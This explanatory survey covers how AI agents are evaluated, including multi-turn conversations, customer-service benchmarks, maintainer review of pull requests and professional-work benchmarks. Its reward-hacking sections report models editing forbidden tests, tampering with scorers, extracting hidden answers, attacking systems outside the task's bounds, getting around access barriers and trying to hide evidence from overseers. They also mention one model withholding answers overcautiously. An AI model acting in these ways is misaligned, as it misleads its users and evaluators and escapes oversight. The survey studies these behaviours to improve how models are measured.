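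Newer models have overcome part of the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models, including some from 2026. On average, the models solved 91.7% of the tasks when they received each task in one message and 55.4% when they received it in pieces. The table gives the two percentages in that order.

| Model | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths | Source |
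|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 | Laban and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 | Chen and colleagues |

The finding that every model gets badly lost on every kind of task no longer holds for code. On the other tasks in the table, the newer scores look no better than the old ones, but the newer test was stricter. Laban's team ended a conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer, while Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply. Chen and colleagues also capped replies in conversation at 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning, which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length.

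Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks, which could mean that they all fail the same tasks, perhaps because of a flaw in how the researchers split or scored them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because training raised Gemma 4's score from 42% to 64% on database queries and from 40% to 83% on tool calls. The researchers trained the model on conversations while a frozen copy of it saw the complete task in one message, and adjusted the model's word probabilities to match the copy's. The model already had the necessary skill and mainly needed to learn to use it in conversation. Some of the gain on tool calls may come from learning the format, since those tasks require function calls without explanations.

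The models that score highest on complete instructions don't always drop the least when the instructions are spread over a conversation. Grok 4.5 did best on complete instructions in the experiments by Li, Li and colleagues, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped less in conversation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models could look up documents, Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points on complete questions but lost the whole lead when the questions came in pieces.

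Users also change their minds. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a chef has bought 4 bags of onions. The user suggests changing the number to 2, rejects that change, then says that each bag weighs 50 pounds and the onions cost $1.50 per pound. The right answer is still $300. Rejected suggestions like this lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%, compared with 49.9% for suggestions the user accepted. Two harmless questions about the number of bags or a similar detail lowered it to 51.0%. In another task, the user rejected a change in someone's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per job, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90.

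Among the answers that became wrong after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected content. The researchers suggest that models treat anything the user has mentioned as if it still applies. The figure may overstate how often this happens, because the check also covered explanations, where a model might mention the rejected content only to say that the user had rejected it.

Simple forgetting is a less likely explanation for the strongest models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation, including after software has compressed the history to fit the context window. GPT-5 gave the right answer at every stage in 76 of 100 cases, while the open models degraded much more. However, finding an old fact is easier than working out whether it still applies.

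### Serving a customer under a company's rules

A customer service agent has to deal with all of this and also obey its employer. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. Its reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the intended one, and r_output is 1 if the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know. If either is 0, the agent fails.

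Yusuf Rossi, one of the simulated customers, wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent, built on GPT-4o, has to find out everything he wants to exchange before it acts. Rossi first says he would like "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for details, and he describes the keyboard. The exact model he wants is out of stock, so he settles for one without a backlight. The agent asks him to confirm and exchanges the keyboard. Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one and offers to exchange that too, but the policy doesn't allow a second exchange on the order.

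Each step looks like good service on its own, but the agent failed to foresee that the first exchange would rule out the second. It had been told that there was more than one item, and the rule was in its instructions. Asking one more question before the first exchange would have prevented this.

A company with thousands of customers also needs to know whether an agent will get the same request right every time. *τ-bench* therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate is

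pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take two agents that each attempt two tasks four times.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

For Agent A's second task, C(2, 2) / C(4, 2) = 1/6, so pass^2 is (1 + 1/6) / 2 ≈ 0.58. Both agents succeed in three quarters of their attempts, but only Agent A has a task that a company could safely give it.

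GPT-4o, the highest scorer in 2024, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks, but its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. If every shop task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 0.61⁸ ≈ 2% of the time, so it must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others. These scores don't show how well current agents perform.

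The benchmark's faults matter more as agents improve, because they may account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Yao and colleagues read through 40 of GPT-4o's failures on the shop tasks and traced 4 to typing errors or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then fixed. An agent can also pass despite breaking the policy, for example by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm. The shop tasks hardly test whether an agent reads the policy, since GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% without it. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, removing the policy cut the score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

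Later versions make the conversations more demanding. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds 114 telephone support tasks in which the customer can also use tools, so the agent has to keep track of changes it didn't make. τ-trait, which *CAST* (2026) uses, gives the simulated customers more varied personalities and adds tasks in telecom and telehealth.

### Whether a simulated user is a fair test

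A language model playing a customer may make mistakes that might be blamed on the agent. Manual checks suggest this is uncommon. Laban and colleagues found errors in the simulation in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, and errors that hurt the model under test in fewer than 2%. Chen and colleagues found that 98.6% of the messages meant to convey part of a task did so correctly.

A simulated user can convey the facts correctly and still behave unlike a person. Laban's simulated users reveal one fact at a time, which may make the task harder for a model than real conversation would. But they always supply everything the model needs and never give up in frustration. The researchers think their results probably understate the problem in real use, which is plausible, but a simulation can't confirm it. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) simulates less ideal exchanges, with miscommunication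 and changing wishes.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) avoids the problem by using follow-up questions that real patients asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and the other models also got worse. This is evidence that the decline isn't caused only by simulation. However, patients' later questions may be harder, and the study has no single-message versions of the conversations to rule this out.

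A deeper objection is that these benchmarks assume a single right intention. Many users leave details open because they have no preference, and an agent that asked about every detail would be a nuisance. *τ-bench* deals with this by refining each customer's instructions until only one outcome is correct. This makes scoring reliable but can penalise a good idea. For example, the airline's policy bars flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets any passenger pay to change cabin. An agent might upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. If the stored answer is a refusal, this would count as a failure, even if the policy allows it and the customer would gladly pay.

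*SWE-Clar* has better evidence of what its clients wanted, because it draws on their actual conversations with freelancers, though GPT-6 Astra inferred some of the requirements from context. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, uses models' behaviour to decide which unstated requirements are fair. A requirement counts as inferable from the task if most models implement it without being told, and as ambiguous otherwise. This rule could excuse models for missing a requirement that most of them overlook, just as a majority vote in Opper's car wash test would have marked walking as the right answer. *TestJack* acknowledges the related problem that agents may recognise a requirement but skip it because the tests they trained on gave no credit for it.

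## Passing the check without serving the purpose

Reinforcement learning on automatic checks can let a model skip requirements that no test covers, and can even reward it for avoiding the work altogether. Such reward hacking can develop even in a model that understands what the task is for.

### How training can teach a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a model on difficult programming problems and rewards every attempt that passes the tests. In 1% of attempts, the model takes a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem. These attempts earn the same reward as real solutions.

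Let p be the share of attempts that use a shortcut, c the chance that a shortcut passes and h the chance that an honest attempt passes. In the simplest version of this training, the model learns to imitate its own passing attempts. Each round then changes the odds of a shortcut to

p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p)) × (c / h).

If shortcuts pass 80% of the time and honest attempts pass 10% of the time, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows eightfold each round. In three rounds, the share of shortcuts rises from 1% to about 7%, then 39%, then 84%. On easy problems, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, shortcuts slowly become rarer. They spread on problems where honest attempts rarely pass, which are also the problems where a model has the most to learn. This is a simplification, because in real training honest attempts improve and pass more often over time.

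Developers can withhold the reward when they catch a shortcut. If they catch a share d of the successful ones, c shrinks to c(1 − d), and shortcuts stop spreading only if

d ≥ 1 − h/c,

which is 87.5% in this example. Below that rate, training favours whichever shortcuts the developers are worst at catching.

### What a model says after it has cheated

By 2025, evaluators were finding such behaviour in finished models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems' abilities, tested models on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored machine learning research problems. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts that models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated on these tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by interfering with how the scoring program measured time. METR reported in June 2025 that a model that had cheated would say users would not want this when asked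 about it.

That answer counts against the simplest explanation, which is that the model doesn't know what the task is for. A model that thought the user wanted a doctored score would have no reason to disown it. However, the question is a strong hint, as it is when a model recommends walking to the car wash and is then asked how the car will get washed. The answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it used that knowledge while working.

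### Tests that no honest program can pass

A model can pass an ordinary benchmark by solving the task or by taking a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making the tasks impossible. They took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and real software repairs from SWE-bench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written specification. The instructions gave the specification priority over the tests, so any pass violated the instructions and the ideal score was 0%.

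The benchmark has two versions. If the specification requires f(2) to be 4, the test in the "one-off" version requires 5 instead, and the tests in the "conflicting" version require both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the original correct solution and an empty one against the altered tests, and discarded any alteration that either passed. They didn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the test files, although the instructions prohibited changing them. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on what had failed.

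GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Some of these passes may be reasonable, because an agent could take an odd test as a more precise statement of what the user wants, as a programmer might when a bug report is vague. That reasoning doesn't apply to the conflicting tests, since no consistent program returns both 4 and 5 for the same input. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The models passed much less often on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

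More capable models generally had higher cheating rates, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of this trend may come from the measure, which counts an attempted shortcut only if it passes, so a model that tries to cheat and fails can still get a good score. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 often left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them by other means, which followed the instruction not to edit the tests but broke a more important one.

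Instructions made a large difference on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts. With instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, which was the strictest prompt, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. One of the loose prompts called only for a function that followed the specification, so something else, such as training or the feedback on failed submissions, must have led the models to try to pass the tests.

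On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording helped less, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for every model, but it also worsened results on ordinary tasks.

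Catching shortcuts afterwards is harder. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones. In the training example above, a monitor that caught 65% of shortcuts would slow their spread but not stop it.

### What the logs of ordinary benchmarks contain

Most benchmarks contain no impossible tasks, so evaluators have to look at what agents did. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and kept complete logs. They searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find specified kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

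On AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the web, some agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific computing benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests. Eight looked-up answers are too few to change the leaderboard rankings substantially. However, checking the flagged logs shows only whether the flags are right, so the tool that flagged them may have missed other shortcuts.

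The logs also contained different failures that received the same score. An agent that gives no answer scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details before giving a wrong answer. Some agents booked flights with the wrong card. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so cautiously that it withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed. It lost points as a result, while other agents gained points by guessing.

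Flaws in the evaluation setup can also inflate scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, included actual test cases among its worked examples, and they discarded the scaffold's results. They had already paid for the runs and had not detected the problem from the scores alone. Even when code passes its tests legitimately, a human reviewer might not accept it.

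### Three measurements of one model

Shortcuts can make a score almost impossible to interpret, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It gives the model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon H is the length at which that curve crosses 50%:

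P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls.

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

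Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks lasting about 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 3/10 and the horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7/10 and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 3/6 and the horizon is about 16 hours. The table shows this example alongside METR's estimates.

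| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while the tasks take people a day at most. Any such figure depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. Discarding the cheating attempts doesn't help much, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

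METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Of the three figures, this is the closest to what a user needs to know, because it reflects how often the model does the job as specified. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if there had been no shortcut. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which makes 270 hours hard to believe as a measure of ability.

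METR also notes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It did the work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Rates in newer models

Anthropic also gives its models impossible coding problems, with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the cheating rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The technology site All Things How gives the rates for Claude Opus 4.7.

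| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so they may come from as few as 40 attempts, and small differences mean little. But the drop for Claude Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss. It was as prone to cheat as its predecessor when the instructions didn't mention cheating, but mentioning it reduced the newer model's cheating rate far more. Such instructions can also increase cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it (31.6% versus 24%), while Claude Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

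OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a marked improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in surrounding systems that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48.2%.

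Astra did less well in office tasks where it ran into a barrier, such as an access error or a content policy. It looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards it uses in its products.

The zero result on the planted answers is also less conclusive than it looks. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning on those problems often discussed how it would be graded, mainly whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model may be more careful on a task it identifies as a possible test than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI says that it had not trained the model on traps of this kind but that its training did penalise cheating on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that the effect of that training extended to new situations.

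In a small comparison on its own coding test, the software security company Endor Labs confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Claude Fable 5.1, 38 by Claude Opus 5 and none by Astra. The company partly attributes the absence of confirmed cheating to Astra's scaffold, which confined the agent to one folder and a set of approved commands. This closed off the easy ways to find a finished solution. The Claude models ran in a more permissive scaffold, so the figures don't separate the models' own tendencies from the effects of the scaffolds.

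### Ignorance of the purpose, or a different goal

A model that cheats may not understand what the task is for, or it may understand but have learned in training to pursue the score. The behaviour looks the same in both cases. A clearer explanation should help a model that doesn't understand the purpose, but one that has learned to pursue the score needs different rewards or fewer opportunities to cheat.

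Some of the evidence is consistent with models not knowing what the user permits. Transformer reports that OpenAI blames Sol's behaviour on "overeagerness to complete the task" and on reading instructions too permissively. On this account, the model treats anything that isn't forbidden as allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

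In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of the task in its written reasoning every time, and often went on to exceed them. It frequently asked for permission, and sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated replies, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. This is stronger evidence than an answer given afterwards, because the relevant knowledge was present before Astra acted. But AISI also reports that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only targets it believed to be imaginary, the runs would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

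Attempts to hide misbehaviour are also hard to explain if a model has no information that anyone would object to it. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked.

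So ignorance of the purpose is a poor explanation for the clearest cases. A better one is that training has replaced the user's goal with the score, but this doesn't explain all the evidence. A model whose only goal was to pass would not go from cheating on nearly every task to cheating on 1% because of a few extra sentences in the prompt, as GPT-5 did. Nor would it so readily flag a task for a human when given the option, since flagging doesn't count as a pass.

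More plausibly, the purpose and the check both influence what a model does, and their relative strength depends on the situation. Similarly, in the car wash distance experiment, the need for the car shifted the models' answers but did not override the short distance. The check has the most influence when honest attempts keep failing and the agent has no accepted way to stop. Training on hard problems with automatic tests creates those conditions, though none of these studies follows a single model through training to show that the habit begins there.

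Letting an agent report failure is therefore one of the easier precautions a user can take. It didn't work equally well for every model, and an agent can abuse it by giving up too early. But the user is still better informed when the agent reports that it couldn't solve the problem than when it passes the check without solving it.

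## Finished work judged by the people who would use it

Code can pass its tests without any cheating and still not be good enough for any software project to accept. In open-source software, the people who look after a project's code, called maintainers, decide what to accept. A contributor sends them a proposed change, called a pull request, and they either merge it or ask for improvements. They consider things that tests rarely measure, such as whether the next person can understand the code.

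### Code that passes but needs more work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) makes a small comparison between passing automated tests and producing work that a maintainer could merge. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests, which it never saw, in 38% of attempts. The researchers also read 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

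Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of these still had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which a mature project needs so that later changes don't break the new code, and three had poor or missing documentation. The code could also be odd. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Its code adds one to a count to get the number of visible characters, then checks whether the result is zero, which can never happen. The check does no harm, but a maintainer would have to work out why it is there.

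METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 pull requests usable, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed, a third of the time the whole job took a human developer. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers had the finished human solution to compare with, so someone without it might need longer. METR also concluded that the tasks didn't depend on private knowledge, since both projects hold their discussions in public. The agent could have learned what good documentation looked like from the surrounding code.

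METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing which ones came from AI. The pull requests addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted each model's score for the maintainers' inconsistency:

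adjusted score = share of solutions merged / 0.68.

If the maintainers merged 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, and the models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the maintainers' merge rates were about a third to a half of the test pass rates. The gap is large with or without the adjustment, but its size depends on how much of the disagreement is noise.

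Some rejected solutions didn't properly fix the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, though both estimates are unstable because few of the tasks are long. METR didn't report repair times in this study.

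These agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The results don't cover models released since September 2025.

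Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains a more general difficulty with tasks from open-source projects. People wrote the original problem reports as part of long exchanges, so the report, the accepted solution and the tests don't always match. An agent that sees only the report may lack information the human contributor got by asking.

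### Two tests of professional work

Most professional work has no tests to pass, so *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, uses expert judgment to evaluate models. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years of experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client from a spreadsheet of prices. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better.

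*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The benchmark is from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Each project has a brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators decide by majority whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators aren't the original clients, so their verdict is an informed guess at what a client would do. When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

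Scores on both benchmarks have risen substantially. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval by February 2026. Progress on the Remote Labor Index came later and was faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Scale Labs' more exact figures give the next two models in that ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 21.25% and 20.83%, which puts them one project apart out of 240.

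| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them from their own work experience | Mostly freelance projects already completed |
| Average time for a human | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Time spent on each judgement | More than an hour | 11 minutes |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
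| Best later score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

Some of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index comes from the scaffold. Agents in the first evaluations had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The higher scores measure what a well-equipped agent can now do, but they don't isolate how much of the gain came from the model.

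A percentage of preferred work doesn't translate directly into time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional needs if they try the model once, review its work, and do the task themselves when the work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, so it took about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. If an expert tries GPT-5 first and does the task alone whenever the model loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as before. With these working and review times, a model needs a win rate above about 28% to save any time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so trying it first would have slowed the experts down.

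The formula probably understates the benefit in one respect, because it assumes that the expert throws away any work that loses the comparison. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated nearly half of its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's version. But they also rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic because of errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These make up at most one in fifty of all tasks, but the formula leaves out the harm they cause, which could outweigh all the time saved.

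### Why one score started so much higher

The two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other and tested some of the same models. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A difference that large can't be due to the model or the grading standard, since both benchmarks tested GPT-5 and compared its work with a professional's.

Missing context can't explain it either, because, as Brand and Burnham point out, both benchmarks supply everything the task requires. They also suggest that longer projects are harder, and on GDPval the models did win less often on longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the longer ones. They couldn't do some of the quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish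 some digital art or coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

The type of deliverable seems to matter more. GDPval's tasks mostly end in text or office documents, which language models handle well. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming, so their benchmark leans towards pictures, sound and 3D design. One project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. An agent may understand what the client wants and still be unable to model the earbuds. The early agents also had poor tools for such work, but this explains only part of their low scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of the projects after the first round of upgrades.

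Accepting or rejecting whole projects also makes progress look abrupt. Suppose a project has ten requirements, the agent meets each one independently with probability q, and the client accepts the work only if it meets them all. The chance of acceptance is then q¹⁰, which is about 3% at q = 0.7, 11% at q = 0.8 and 35% at q = 0.9. An agent could therefore improve steadily at each part of the job for a long time while clients rejected nearly everything, and then its success rate would rise quickly. The early results are consistent with this. When Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare different agents' work, newer models generally did better, although almost none of the work was acceptable.

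Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* publishes two kinds of score for 122 long professional tasks, which it checks automatically. The first counts only complete successes, and the second also gives credit for partial ones.

| Model | Tasks passed in full | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

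Opus 5.5 passed one more task than Astra but has a lower partial-credit score. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user can finish incomplete work. Partial credit is a reasonable measure for a professional who will check and complete the job, but a client who can't repair a floor plan gets very little from one that is three quarters right.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says that scores on the Remote Labor Index double every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is about four doublings, which fits that rate. But the score can double only once more, to about 83%, and the benchmark excludes teamwork and jobs that involve talking to the client. It therefore doesn't test whether an agent can decide when to call the client about an unclear brief, as a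 freelancer normally would.

### Whether a model can stand in for the client

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. On two newer models, it accepted two to three times as many projects as the human evaluators did (17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Claude Opus 4.8). It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

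For example, one client wanted a new floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supplied was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and a judge that can't use the software well may look only at the picture. Such a judge can miss more flaws as models get better at producing convincing work.

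Human evaluators also disagree with each other. In GDPval, two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often, at 66%. The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this reflects how few projects they accepted. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and the evaluators' reliability matters more now that the best agent succeeds on two projects in five.

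### Purpose, skill or missing context

An agent's work might be rejected because the agent misunderstood what the work was for, lacked the skill to do it, or didn't know something a colleague would have known. On the Remote Labor Index, lack of skill seems to explain most of the early rejections. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that evaluators described in roughly 400 reviews, counting more than one problem per piece of work where necessary. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the work, missing parts 35.7%, corrupted files 17.6% and inconsistencies 14.8%. One agent delivered an 8-second video to a client who had asked for 8 minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Avoiding these mistakes didn't require any insight into the client's purpose.

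Patwardhan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 would produce better work if it were told to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The model could recognise these faults but usually hadn't checked for them, much like the agents that measured blocks carelessly when they also had to build a tower. However, 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%, so the failure to check was only part of the problem.

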